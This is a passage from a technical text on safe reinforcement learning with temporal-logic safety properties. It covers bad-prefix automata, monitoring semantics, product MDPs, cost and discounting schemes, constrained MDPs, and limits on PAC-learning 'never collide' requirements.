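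An automaton that waits for the robot to send its next code needs to store only one earlier code. It guesses in advance which code the robot will repeat, then compares that code with the new one. It misses the bad prefix that ends with the signal, but it accepts a longer one a few steps later. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton "tight" if it accepts every bad prefix and "fine" if it accepts only bad prefixes, including at least one for each violating trace. They left open whether every safety formula has a reasonably small fine automaton. Kupferman and Lampert (2006) proved in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties* that 2^O(n) states are always enough.

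Their construction counts visits to accepting states. It uses two Büchi automata, one for the requirement and one for its violations. Suppose the first has K states, none of them superfluous, and the second has N states, m of them accepting. If a run of the violation automaton visits accepting states more than m·K times on a finite trace, that trace is a bad prefix. The proof is by contradiction:

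1. Suppose the trace is not a bad prefix. Then the requirement automaton also has a run on it.
2. Each visit pairs one of the m accepting states with one of the K states of the requirement automaton. With more than m·K visits, some pair must occur twice.
3. Repeat the part of the trace between those two visits for ever. The violation automaton accepts the resulting infinite trace, because it keeps returning to the same accepting state.
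4. The requirement automaton accepts it too. For a safety property, every infinite run counts as accepting once the superfluous states are gone.
5. No trace can both satisfy and violate the requirement, so the assumption was false.

The fine automaton combines the violation automaton with a counter, so it needs N·(m·K + 1) states. With N = K = 20 and m = 5, it needs 2,020 states, while the subset construction on the requirement automaton could produce over a million.

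#### The price on "never collide"

The smaller automaton may detect violations later. Kupferman and Vardi illustrate this on G p with an automaton that accepts one step after p first fails. Counting visits produces the same delay for G ¬collision. The requirement automaton has one state, so K = 1. The violation automaton has two states, "no collision yet" and "collision seen", and only the second is accepting, so m = 1. Detecting a violation therefore requires more than one visit to "collision seen".

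| Position on the crash run | Labels | Visits so far | Tight automaton | Fine automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | {fast} | 0 | no report | no report |
| 4 | {collision} | 1 | violation | no report |
| 5 | {collision} | 2 | violation | violation |

A one-step delay in detecting a bad prefix hardly matters when checking a design, because the checker examines every continuation anyway. During an episode, the delay can cause the automaton to miss the crash, because a simulator that stops on impact never reaches position 5.

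This formula doesn't need the counter. The violation automaton can never leave "collision seen", so a designer can make it accept on the first visit without losing anything. Kupferman and Lampert note that the same shortcut gives a fine automaton for many formulas. Their construction is for the others, where no single state guarantees a violation.

The saving also depends on the automaton being nondeterministic, as it is when it guesses the repeated code. The learning methods in the next section combine the automaton's state with the agent's, which requires a deterministic automaton. For the security codes, the same next code can violate the requirement after one set of used codes and satisfy it after another. Every deterministic automaton therefore has to distinguish all these sets, even if it may report violations late, and the second exponential blow-up returns.

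A monitor never has to build the whole automaton, so these figures overstate the memory it needs. It can store only the current set of Büchi states, using one bit per state, and update that set at each step. Many common requirements also have small automata. For example, the response pattern "answer within k steps" needs only k + 2 states.

### Regular safety properties beyond LTL

Every safety property that LTL can express is regular, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise its bad prefixes, but some regular safety properties cannot be expressed in LTL.

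Suppose a robot must send a heartbeat signal at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may or may not send one at the steps between. Three states are enough:

| State | After {heartbeat} | After ∅ |
|---|---|---|
| even step | odd step | violated |
| odd step | even step | even step |
| violated | violated | violated |

The formula heartbeat ∧ G (heartbeat → XX heartbeat) is too strict. If the robot sends an optional heartbeat at step 3, the formula also requires one at steps 5, 7, 9 and so on.

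No other LTL formula works either. If a trace has a heartbeat at every step except step i, counting from 0, it violates the requirement when i is even and satisfies it when i is odd. But a formula with n nested X's has the same truth value on all such traces with i > n, because X refers to a fixed distance ahead and the other operators cannot express parity.

The automaton shows the same limit. Reading {heartbeat} repeatedly makes it alternate between two states, a simple form of counting. Alechina and her co-authors use the fact that automata built from LTL formulas are counter-free, meaning that no repeated input makes them cycle through several states in this way.

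A designer can work around the problem by adding a label, even, that the labelling function sets at every second step, and then requiring G (even → heartbeat). The designer can also write the automaton directly, so the problem is more a limit of LTL than of monitoring.

### True, false and undecided

So far the monitor has had two outputs, "violation" and "no violation yet". LTL3, a version of LTL for monitoring, separates the second into two cases. For a finite trace t and a formula φ, the verdict is:

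- true if every infinite continuation of t satisfies φ;
- false if no infinite continuation of t satisfies φ;
- undecided otherwise.

The verdict is true if t is a good prefix and false if t is a bad prefix. Since the good prefixes of φ are the bad prefixes of ¬φ, a monitor can produce all three verdicts (true, false and undecided) by running two bad-prefix automata in parallel, one for φ and one for ¬φ. The verdict for G ¬collision is always undecided or false, because the formula has no good prefixes.

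For some formulas, the verdict can stay undecided however the trace continues. One example is (G F charged) ∨ X green. If the light is green at the second step, the verdict is true. If not, G F charged remains, and no finite trace can settle it. Amjad and colleagues prove that this never happens with a safety property. If no extension of a trace were bad, every continuation would satisfy the property, and the trace would already be good. So while the verdict on a safety property is undecided, a violation is still possible.

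A monitor cannot work out the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first step, F a and F ¬a are both undecided, but F a ∨ F ¬a is already true, because a is either true or false at the first step. F b and F ¬c are also both undecided, but in their case the disjunction F b ∨ F ¬c is undecided too.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, who introduced LTL3, concluded that nobody could define the meaning of an LTL3 formula from the meanings of its parts, as the table in the first section does for ordinary LTL. Amjad and colleagues show that this is possible if each part contributes more than a verdict. They assign every formula two sets of traces, those that settle it as true and those that settle it as false. For φ ∨ ψ, they take the traces that settle either part as true and add every finite trace whose continuations all end up in that set. For F a ∨ F ¬a, this adds the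 empty trace.

They also prove that these sets correspond exactly to the ordinary meaning of LTL formulas. A designer can therefore use the formulas from the previous section as instructions for a monitor without changing what they require. The proofs take up over 2,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL.

### When the episode ends

LTL over finite traces, often written LTLf, treats a finite trace as the whole history, with nothing after it. G φ then holds if φ holds at every step of the trace, and F φ holds only if φ holds at some step in it. X φ usually requires that a next step exists.

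| Finite trace | Formula | LTL3 | Finite-trace LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking run, first five steps | G ¬collision | undecided | true |
| Crash run, stopped at (0,3) | G ¬collision | undecided | true |
| Crash run, first five steps | G ¬collision | false | false |
| Crash run, stopped at (0,3) | F fast | true | true |
| Braking run, first five steps | F fast | undecided | false |
| {warning} | G (warning → X horn) | undecided | false |

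An episode that ends without a collision satisfies G ¬collision under the finite-trace reading. This is sensible if the task is over and someone has switched the robot off, but misleading if a time limit cut the episode short, as at (0,3). A success rate computed under this reading would rise if the designer shortened the episodes.

The last row shows the opposite error, a false violation. The warning came at the final step, so the robot had no chance to sound the horn, but the formula fails because X requires another step. Some versions of the logic avoid this by adding a weaker X that always holds at the end of the trace.

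Another logic, RV-LTL, combines the two approaches. It keeps the definite verdicts of LTL3 but replaces "undecided" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", using finite-trace LTL to choose between them. Amjad and colleagues say that the only presumptive verdict a safety property can receive is "presumably true". This requires the weaker X, because otherwise the warning example would be presumably false. For properties that are not safety properties, the presumptive verdict can depend on when the record ends. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that flashes on and off for ever. "The light is on infinitely often" is presumably true if the record ends with the light on, and presumably false if it ends one step later.

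### Automata and past formulas in practice

Software for safe learning represents these automata in several ways, and the differences can reverse a monitor's output. In MASA-Safe-RL, the Python library described earlier, accepting states are violations. The library does not store a full table. As MASA-Safe-RL's documentation explains, each edge has a condition on the current labels, called a guard, and the automaton follows the first edge whose guard holds. If no guard holds, it stays where it is. The alarm automaton needs only four edges:

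| From | Guard | To |
|---|---|---|
| idle | alarm ∧ ¬reset ∧ stopped | waiting |
| idle | alarm ∧ ¬reset ∧ ¬stopped | violated |
| waiting | reset | idle |
| waiting | ¬stopped | violated |

The order of the last two edges matters because both guards hold if the robot starts moving at the same step as the reset. The formula allows this move, and the order shown leads to "idle", but the reverse order would report a violation. Omitting an edge is more dangerous. Without the second row, the automaton stays in "idle" if the robot is moving when the alarm sounds, and the monitor reports nothing. In a Büchi automaton, a missing edge instead ends the run and so counts towards a violation. A Büchi automaton copied edge by edge into MASA-Safe-RL would therefore miss violations.

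Research on shields often uses the opposite convention for accepting states. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses a safety automaton with a set of safe states and no transitions from unsafe states back to safe ones. The automaton accepts a finite trace if the trace ends in a safe state. If the transition table is complete, swapping accepting and non-accepting states converts one convention to the other. If a designer forgets the swap, a monitor for G ¬collision reports a violation at every step before the crash and none afterwards. Running the monitor on one safe trace and one known violation reveals the mistake.

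#### Formulas about the past

A designer can also avoid drawing an automaton by writing the rule in terms of the past. The operator S ("since") is the past counterpart of U: φ S ψ holds if ψ held at some step up to now and φ has held at every step after it. The alarm formula then becomes

G ((¬reset S (alarm ∧ ¬reset)) → stopped).

The part before the arrow means that an alarm is in force. A monitor needs to store one bit to evaluate it. An alarm is in force now if there is no reset now and either an alarm sounds now or one was in force at the previous step. If the bit is true and the robot is moving, the monitor reports a violation. The two values of the bit are the states "waiting" and "idle".

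A monitor for a past formula stores the truth value of each subformula from the previous step. Its work per step is proportional to the formula's length, however long the agent has been running. With n subformulas, there are at most 2^n combinations of stored values, so the deterministic automaton has at most exponentially many states. This is consistent with the double exponential for ordinary LTL, because some rules are much longer in past form. For k-bit security codes, a past formula would need roughly 2^k subformulas to distinguish all the sets of used codes.

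#### Pure-past action masking

Alechina and her co-authors use past formulas to decide which actions an agent may take. In pure-past action masking, each action has its own formula about the history so far, and the agent can choose the action only while that formula is true. For the water tank whose valve must keep each position for at least three seconds, the formulas are:

- open the valve: level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → (Y close ∧ YY close));
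- close the valve: level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → (Y open ∧ YY open)).

In the formulas, open and close describe the valve's position, and Y means "at the previous step". The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Opening or closing the valve commits the agent to that position for three seconds. Inflow is up to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, so a tank at 93 litres can reach 99. Outflow is up to 1 litre a second when it is closed, so a tank at 4 litres can fall to 1. The designer had to do this calculation in advance and put the results into the formulas.

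As printed, the two formulas also need a third action that leaves the valve as it is. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 95 a second later, the first formula forbids "open" because the tank is too full, and the second forbids "close" because the valve has just opened. The paper assumes that at least one action is always available, but the designer has to ensure this. The track robot has the same problem, because a mask that forbids only speeds greater than the number of free cells would still let the robot reach (0,3), where the mask forbids every action.

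There are proofs that masking does not prevent an agent from learning the best policy among those that obey the mask, and that masks can express every restriction a shield can if their formulas can refer to the shield's model of the environment. Building a shield from an LTL formula can take doubly exponential time, while a mask multiplies the number of states by at most a single exponential in its length. But the designer of a mask has to translate a requirement on the system's behaviour into a condition for each action.

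They tested masks in two small grid worlds. In the first, a robot served drinks and snacks at a party and was not allowed to give alcohol to children or serve any guest the same kind of item twice. The comparison agent received extra rewards for following these rules but still broke them a median of 164.5 times. The mask ruled out violations by construction, and the masked agent also learned sooner to complete all four deliveries, probably because it had fewer actions to try.

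In the second, a boat was supposed to sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. It lost one point per step and gained three for reaching a checkpoint from the correct direction. An agent without a mask learned to collect points by moving back and forth over a single checkpoint, so it made no net progress. The mask allowed a move west, for example, only if the last checkpoint had been the southern or the eastern one:

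(¬(north ∨ west)) S (south ∨ east).

The agent learned to sail complete laps with such a formula for each direction. Both agents had the same reward function, so the mask alone explains the difference. But both worlds had only 25 cells and correct labels for every relevant fact, and a mask based on wrong labels will permit the wrong actions.

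## Turning the property into a learning objective

A learning algorithm needs a number to optimise, but a bad-prefix automaton only detects whether a trace contains a bad prefix. The obvious number to use is the safety probability, the chance that the agent's trace never contains one. However, reinforcement-learning algorithms add up rewards or costs that depend on the current state and action, while whether a prefix is bad can depend on the whole history. A designer therefore has to include the relevant history in the state and choose costs whose sum reflects the safety probability. Even with the right objective, an agent may be unable to learn it with any guarantee.

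### The product MDP

The product MDP puts the history into the state by pairing each environment state s with an automaton state q. *RECREG* constructs it as follows:

- The states are all pairs (s, q).
- The start is the pair of s₀ and the automaton's state after it reads L(s₀).
- Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading L(s′), and with probability 0 otherwise.
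- A pair is unsafe if q is an accepting state, since accepting states mark bad prefixes.

The actions and rewards stay the same. A program can run the automaton beside the simulator and give the agent both states, so nobody has to build the whole product in advance.

In some papers, including *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023), the automaton instead reads L(s), the label set of the state that the agent is leaving. On the crash run, the product is at (crash, safe) on impact and reaches (crash, violated) one step later. The delay makes no difference on an infinite run, but if a simulator stops on impact, the product never reaches the unsafe pair.

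In the product, the safety probability becomes a question about reaching certain states. The automaton is deterministic, so each run of the environment corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. The product run reaches an unsafe pair exactly when the trace has a bad prefix, so

safety probability = 1 − probability of ever reaching an unsafe pair.

For a fixed policy π, let h(x) be the probability of reaching an unsafe pair from pair x. Then h(x) = 1 if x is unsafe, and otherwise

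h(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) Σ_y P(y | x, a) h(y).

These equations can have several solutions, and the correct one is the smallest non-negative solution. For example, the careful robot at rest at (2,0) stays there forever, so its equation reduces to h = h, which every number satisfies. The smallest non-negative solution, 0, is the true risk. If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can find the correct solution in time polynomial in the size of the product.

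For G ¬collision, the track robot does not need to track the automaton's state. The crash state already records the collision, so only 29 of the 58 pairs can occur, one for each environment state. The robot does need the automaton's state for the alarm formula G (alarm → (stopped W reset)). Suppose that an alarm can sound only while the robot is at rest, so that the formula can be satisfied, and that the environment state includes any signal at the current step. At (6,0) with no signal, the robot should wait if an earlier alarm has not been reset, and otherwise may set off. A policy based only on the environment state has to treat these two situations alike. If it always sets off, it violates the formula during alarms, and if it always waits, the robot never moves.

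Randomising is a poor compromise. A robot that sets off with probability 10% at each quiet step waits ten steps on average when nothing is wrong, but while an alarm is in force it still has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of setting off within ten quiet steps. In the product, the two situations are different states, one with "idle" and one with "waiting", so the policy can set off in the first and wait in the second.

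### Three readings of "never"

"Never collide" can mean three things when applied to a policy:

1. No possible run contains a collision.
2. The probability of a collision is zero.
3. The probability of a collision is at most ε, a small number that the designer chooses.

A run is possible if each of its steps has positive probability. The first two readings differ for some requirements. If a robot tosses a coin at every step, heads eventually comes up with probability 1, even though an endless run of tails is possible. But for a safety property in a finite MDP, the two readings are equivalent. Any possible violating run has a finite bad prefix, whose probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. So if a collision is possible, its probability is above zero. The two readings can differ again in continuous spaces, where a drifting drone may be able to pass through one exact point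 but has probability zero of doing so.

The first reading requires only a list of possible transitions, so it is useful when nobody has measured how likely failures are. But it is very strict, because if the model includes a gust of wind that can push the robot into the wall from anywhere, no policy satisfies the property, however rare the gust is.

The third reading allows such events, but a risk figure means little without a time span. If each step carries an independent risk of 0.001, the chance of 1,000 clean steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of an endless clean run is zero. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 steps at 1% requires a risk of about 0.00001 per step.

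An endless run can still have a positive safety probability if the risk dies out. In a finite product MDP with a fixed policy, this happens only if the agent has some chance of reaching states from which it can never reach an unsafe pair. The track robot can do this by parking. A robot that forever keeps returning to a slightly dangerous state will eventually collide with probability 1, so its designer has to specify ε per shift or per year.

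An estimate of the risk is itself uncertain, so Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, require a minimum confidence as well as a minimum satisfaction probability. They start by treating all satisfaction probabilities as equally plausible and update this belief after each episode. After n episodes without a violation, the confidence that the satisfaction probability is at least p is 1 − pⁿ⁺¹. Reaching 95% confidence takes 298 such episodes for p = 99% and 2,994 for p = 99.9%. For p = 1, the confidence is zero for every n, so testing alone can't establish either of the first two readings.

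The paper's verification procedure, as printed, fails for strict requirements. It rejects a policy as soon as the confidence that the policy falls short of the requirement reaches the required level. If the requirement is 99% satisfaction with 95% confidence, the starting belief already gives a 99% probability that the policy falls short. One episode without a violation lowers this only to 98%, so the procedure rejects every policy after its first episode. Requiring a minimum number of episodes before any rejection would solve the problem.

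### How costs change the requirement

The usual way to train an agent to avoid collisions is to assign a cost to each step labelled collision and minimise the expected total. Many algorithms discount this total, as they do rewards. The table compares three policies, with a cost of 1 per collision step and a discount factor of 0.99.

| Policy | Probability of any collision | Expected collision steps | Expected discounted cost |
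|---|---|---|---|
| Early risk: 10% chance of one collision at step 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Late risk: 20% chance of one collision at step 200 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.027 |
| Pinned robot: 2% chance of hitting a wall at step 10 and staying against it for 50 steps | 2% | 1.00 | 0.714 |

Each column ranks the policies differently. The pinned robot has the highest safety probability and the late risk has the lowest. A learner that minimises the discounted cost chooses the late risk, because 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, so a collision at step 200 counts only 13% as much as an immediate one. The learner doubles the probability of a collision in order to delay it.

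Without discounting, the cost is the expected number of collision steps, and the pinned robot looks worst because its one accident is counted 50 times. Belzner and Wirsing count violations deliberately, since a count gives the learner more detailed feedback than a yes-or-no signal. For a single episode, their cost is zero exactly when the safety formula holds. But when some risk is unavoidable, minimising the average count does not necessarily minimise the probability of any violation.

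If each violation costs at least 1, the probability of a violation still can't exceed the expected undiscounted cost. A limit of 0.01 on that cost therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most 1%, although it excludes some policies that meet the 1% limit. Discounting removes this guarantee. A limit of 0.05 on the discounted cost would admit the late-risk policy, with its 20% chance of a collision, and exclude both of the safer ones.

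In the product MDP, the designer can assign a penalty of 1 when the run first enters an unsafe pair and none afterwards, without discounting. Each run's total penalty is then 1 or 0, so the expected total equals the probability of a violation. However, many convergence proofs rely on a discount factor below 1, which shrinks the errors in the learner's estimates with each update.

### Eventual discounting

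In *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) propose discounting by visits to accepting automaton states instead of by time. They use Büchi automata, in which a satisfying run keeps returning to accepting states, and give the agent a reward of 1 at each visit. The discount factor γ applies once per visit, so the steps between visits add no discounting.

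A choice between two actions motivates the method. Action A leads with certainty to a loop that visits an accepting state at every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Only A satisfies the formula with certainty. Under ordinary discounting, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so the learner prefers B whenever α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 0.503, so the learner accepts a risk of failure of almost 50% in order to collect rewards twice as often. The threshold approaches one half as γ approaches 1, although the paper gives it as one half for every γ. Under eventual discounting, A is worth 1/(1 − γ) and B only α/(1 − γ), so the learner always prefers A.

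*RECREG* applies the same idea to costs in the product MDP. The agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step in an unsafe pair, and only those steps are discounted. Because the automaton can never leave "violated", every violating run costs 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), whether the violation comes at step 10 or step 200. The expected cost is thus the probability of a violation times a constant. With γ = 0.99, the early risk has an expected cost of 10 and the late risk 20, so the two are ranked correctly. The designer must treat all violating runs alike, because if some episodes stop on impact and others continue, the first kind costs 1 and the second up to 100.

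The choice of which states to discount affects how closely a policy's value matches its probability of satisfying the formula. For general formulas, Voloshin and colleagues prove that (1 − γ) times the value differs from the satisfaction probability by at most log(1/γ) · O, where O is the expected number of visits to accepting states on runs that fail the formula. If the accepting states are the violations, a run that never violates makes no such visits, so O is zero and the two quantities are equal for every γ.

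If a designer instead translates G ¬collision directly into a Büchi automaton, whose accepting state is "safe", the agent earns a reward at every collision-free step. Every such step is discounted, so eventual discounting becomes ordinary discounting. After multiplication by (1 − γ), the early risk has a value of 0.910 and the late risk 0.973, so the learner again prefers the wrong policy. This is consistent with the theorem. A run that crashes at step 200 first makes 200 visits to "safe", so the bound on the lost satisfaction probability, 2 log(1/γ) · O, is about 4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 for such runs would require γ of at least 0.999875.

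Eventual discounting also makes the learner sensitive to its starting estimates. A parked robot's estimated risk depends only on the estimated risk of the states it can safely reach, because no discount shrinks that estimate. If the learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every state, the parked robot's estimate can stay at 0.5 indefinitely. Starting at zero avoids this, for the same reason that the smallest solution of the equations for h is the correct one.

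### Constrained MDPs

An objective that contains only the safety probability gives the robot no reason to move. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) avoids this by writing the task into the formula as well and deriving the whole reward from the automaton. For finite MDPs, the paper proves that maximising this reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximising the satisfaction probability. For continuous states, it offers only experimental evidence. However, a single formula can't express that one successful delivery is better than another.

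A constrained MDP (CMDP) keeps the reward and adds a separate cost. The agent maximises its expected total reward among the policies whose expected total cost is at most a limit d. A designer can defend a limit more easily than a penalty, because a limit such as "at most one collision in 100 runs" has a meaning outside the algorithm. The meaning of a 40-point penalty per collision depends on the size of the other rewards. When the transition probabilities are known, linear programming solves finite CMDPs exactly, and several established methods train neural networks on larger ones.

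A common method maximises reward − λ · cost and adjusts the multiplier λ during training, raising it when the cost is above the limit. Belzner and Wirsing adjust the balance between reward and cost according to the learner's confidence that it meets the requirement, so that it concentrates on reward only when it is confident. They acknowledge that the general method ensures safety only once training has converged.

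*RECREG* objects that CMDPs enforce safety only in expectation, which does not guarantee that unsafe events never occur, and that discounted costs constrain long-run behaviour poorly. The second objection is right for the reasons in the table, but it applies to the choice of cost, not to CMDPs in general. The first also depends partly on the choice of cost. If the agent incurs an undiscounted cost of 1 only when it first enters an unsafe pair, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. A CMDP that limits this expected cost to ε expresses the third reading of "never" exactly, and a limit of 0 expresses the second reading.

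The remaining objection is that an expectation may not show where the risk falls. Suppose a robot starts at random from one of 100 positions, and always crashes from one of them but never from the others. Its average risk is 1%, so it meets a limit of 0.01. *RECREG* instead requires a safety probability of at least 1 − ε from every initial state, which excludes this policy. Under either version, an agent can still use its whole risk allowance to go faster. If careful driving earns 1 point and reckless driving earns 3 but always ends in a crash, the best policy under a 1% limit drives recklessly on 1% of runs. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to reject the third reading, whichever algorithm enforces it.

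Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, use no limit at all. They look for the highest reward among the policies that maximise the satisfaction probability. For "never collide", this excludes all risk whenever standing still is safe. They train on reward + λ · V, where V is the value under eventual discounting, and prove that a large enough λ gives the right answer. If rewards per step range from R_min to R_max, and every policy outside the safest group falls short of the best V by more than g, then λ must exceed

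(R_max − R_min) / (g(1 − γ)).

The numerator divided by (1 − γ) is the most that any policy can gain in discounted reward, so when λ is above this threshold, no gain can make up for the loss in V. If the track robot earns one point per cell, γ = 0.99 and g = 0.1, then λ must exceed 3,000.

The assumption of a gap g is strong. If the agent can randomise, it can make a fatal action as rare as it likes, and so come arbitrarily close to the best V without reaching it, which leaves no gap. Shah and colleagues note that the conditions for the gap are often unknown and treat λ as a setting to tune. They also report that trained policies often ignore the formula and pursue the ordinary reward, because the signal from the formula is so rare. They therefore reward partial progress through the automaton. This helps with tasks such as visiting three regions in turn, but the automaton for "never collide"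 has only one safe state, so there is no progress to reward.

### Why "never" is hard to learn

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate them from samples. The standard guarantee for such an agent is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses any error margin η and failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return a policy whose value is within η of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/η, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee must hold in every MDP, whatever its transition probabilities.

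Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that the first H steps always determine whether it holds, for some fixed H. X fast is finitary because the first two label sets determine whether it holds. G ¬collision is not finitary because a collision could still follow any number of collision-free steps. The finitary formulas are those that are both safety and co-safety properties.

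They explain the problem with two MDPs that have the same three states: g, where the agent starts, and h and q, where it stays for ever once it arrives. There are two actions:

| Action in g | First MDP | Second MDP |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| a₂ | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

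The agent must satisfy G ¬q, "never reach q", but does not know which MDP it is in. In the first MDP, always choosing a₁ satisfies the formula with probability 1, while always choosing a₂ leads to q with probability 1, however small p is. In the second MDP, the effects of a₁ and a₂ are swapped.

Until the agent sees a transition out of g, the two MDPs produce identical data. The probability of seeing one in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 9.5% for p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10⁵. Otherwise the agent has to guess, and no policy is near-optimal in both MDPs, because every policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two add up to 1. The agent therefore finds a near-optimal policy with probability at most 55% in at least one of the MDPs.

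More samples help only if the designer knows how many are enough. The general lower bound is N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p). For δ = 0.1, that is about 1.6 million samples when p = 10⁻⁶ and 1.6 billion when p = 10⁻⁹. No fixed number of samples is enough for every p, because the bound grows without limit as p approaches 0.

A fixed horizon removes this problem. If the agent only has to avoid q for 1,000 steps, always choosing the wrong action leads to q with a probability of about 0.1%. For any error margin above that, the agent doesn't need to know which MDP it is in. Within a fixed horizon, a transition matters only if it is likely enough to show up in a reasonable number of samples.

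The proof extends this to every formula that is not finitary. If a formula is not a co-safety property, some trace satisfies it by repeating a loop forever, but could still turn into a violation after any number of repetitions. For G ¬collision, the loop is ∅ and the step that violates the formula is {collision}. Yang and colleagues build a pair of MDPs in which the agent follows such a loop and leaves it with probability p, in a direction that depends on its action. A symmetric argument covers formulas that are not safety properties. The result applies even if the learner can sample any state and action directly. At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved a weaker theorem, that at least one safety formula is not PAC-learnable.

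Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, which combine five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three learning methods. They used the formula F h in the two-MDP example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples, and the formula F goal in a grid world. Over repeated runs of each combination, they measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability. In the two-MDP example, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 with more samples, but smaller values of p required many more samples to reach 90%.

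Neither formula is a safety property, but this makes no difference in the two-MDP example. A run eventually reaches h or q with probability 1, so F h and G ¬q have the same satisfaction probability under every policy. The experiments show that the central difficulty in the impossibility theorem affects algorithms people use, and that a designer who doesn't know p can't tell from the sample count alone whether training has gone on long enough. They can't confirm the theorem itself, since every algorithm eventually succeeded at each p in the example.

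### Ways round the theorem

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all environments and all of time. Researchers have obtained guarantees by limiting the environments or the time covered, or by changing what the formula means.

#### Fixed horizons

Replacing "never" with "not within H steps" makes the formula finitary. For this case, Yang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of samples needed, with terms that grow with H³ and H⁴. A horizon ten times as long can therefore raise the bound by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, though a learner may need far fewer samples. For a robot that works in shifts, a fixed horizon is almost as good as "never", provided that no shift ends in a state such as (0,3), from which a crash is unavoidable.

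#### Knowledge of the environment

If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, data can be used to rule transitions out. If an action can lead to q, the probability that it never does so in 10,000 trials is less than 0.01%. Brázdil and colleagues used such a bound in 2014 to obtain a PAC guarantee. In the same year, Fu and Topcu obtained one for an agent that knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues (2019) returns a policy with the best error margin it can prove, which may be 1 and therefore worthless. Other work lets the learner sample any state and action it chooses, but that can't be enough by itself, because the theorem covers such learners.

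Perez and colleagues cover all omega-regular properties, a class that includes all of LTL. Their algorithm requires a number T, the recurrence time. A run has reached its long-term behaviour once it enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it keeps visiting every state. T is the number of steps within which a run visits every state of such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − η under any deterministic memoryless policy. The number of samples the algorithm needs is polynomial in T and the other parameters.

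In the two-MDP example with p = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.05, T is about three million steps, the time the agent typically needs to leave g. The designer therefore still needs information about the unknown p to choose T. Perez and colleagues also show how to bound T from the smallest positive transition probability, but the bound can be enormous. For a slippery version of the track robot with 29 states and a smallest probability of 0.1, the bound is about 2 × 10³¹ steps, although the robot would come to rest or crash far sooner.

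*RECREG*, from 2026, assumes that there is a horizon H such that if an action's total risk reaches the permitted level, its risk within H steps does too. This is plausible for many physical systems, since a car that can no longer stop in time will hit the obstacle within seconds. The assumption fails for slow damage or rare faults. The model-based version also requires the agent to try each action in each state on the order of (H/ε′)² |S| log(|A||S|/δ) times, where ε′ is smaller than the risk permitted per step.

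For the track robot, with H = 10, three actions, δ = 0.05 and a total risk of 1% spread over 1,000 steps, the bound is roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ trials per state and action, ignoring a constant factor. This is a worst case. Practical learners need much less data, but the theorem doesn't cover them when they use less. For endless runs, the permitted risk per step must shrink towards zero to keep the total below ε, so the required number of trials grows without limit. The result is therefore consistent with that of Yang and colleagues.

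#### Discounted versions of the logic

Another option is to change the meaning of G. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 2017, each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps. If G expires with probability 1% at each step, G ¬collision means that no collision occurs before a random deadline, which is about 100 steps away on average.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that this objective and two other discounted objectives from the literature can be learned with a guarantee. The number of samples required must be finite, but not necessarily polynomial. Their condition is uniform continuity, which means that for every margin η there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within η of each other. With a discount factor of 0.99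 and costs that total at most 1 before discounting, 459 steps are enough for a margin of 0.01. "Never collide" fails the condition because two runs can agree for any finite number of steps and still score 1 and 0.

Geometric LTL achieves this by ignoring some late collisions. A collision at step 200 violates the formula only if the deadline has not passed, which has probability 0.99²⁰⁰. The early-risk policy therefore satisfies G ¬collision with probability 0.910 and the late-risk policy with probability 0.973. This is the same order that the discounted cost produced, and it is wrong unless the robot really has a 1% chance of being out of service after each step. Eventual discounting restores the correct order by giving late violations their full weight, but this removes the continuity that made learning possible. Its guarantee concerns the best policy under the objective and does not cover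 how many samples the agent needs to find it.

#### Collisions during learning

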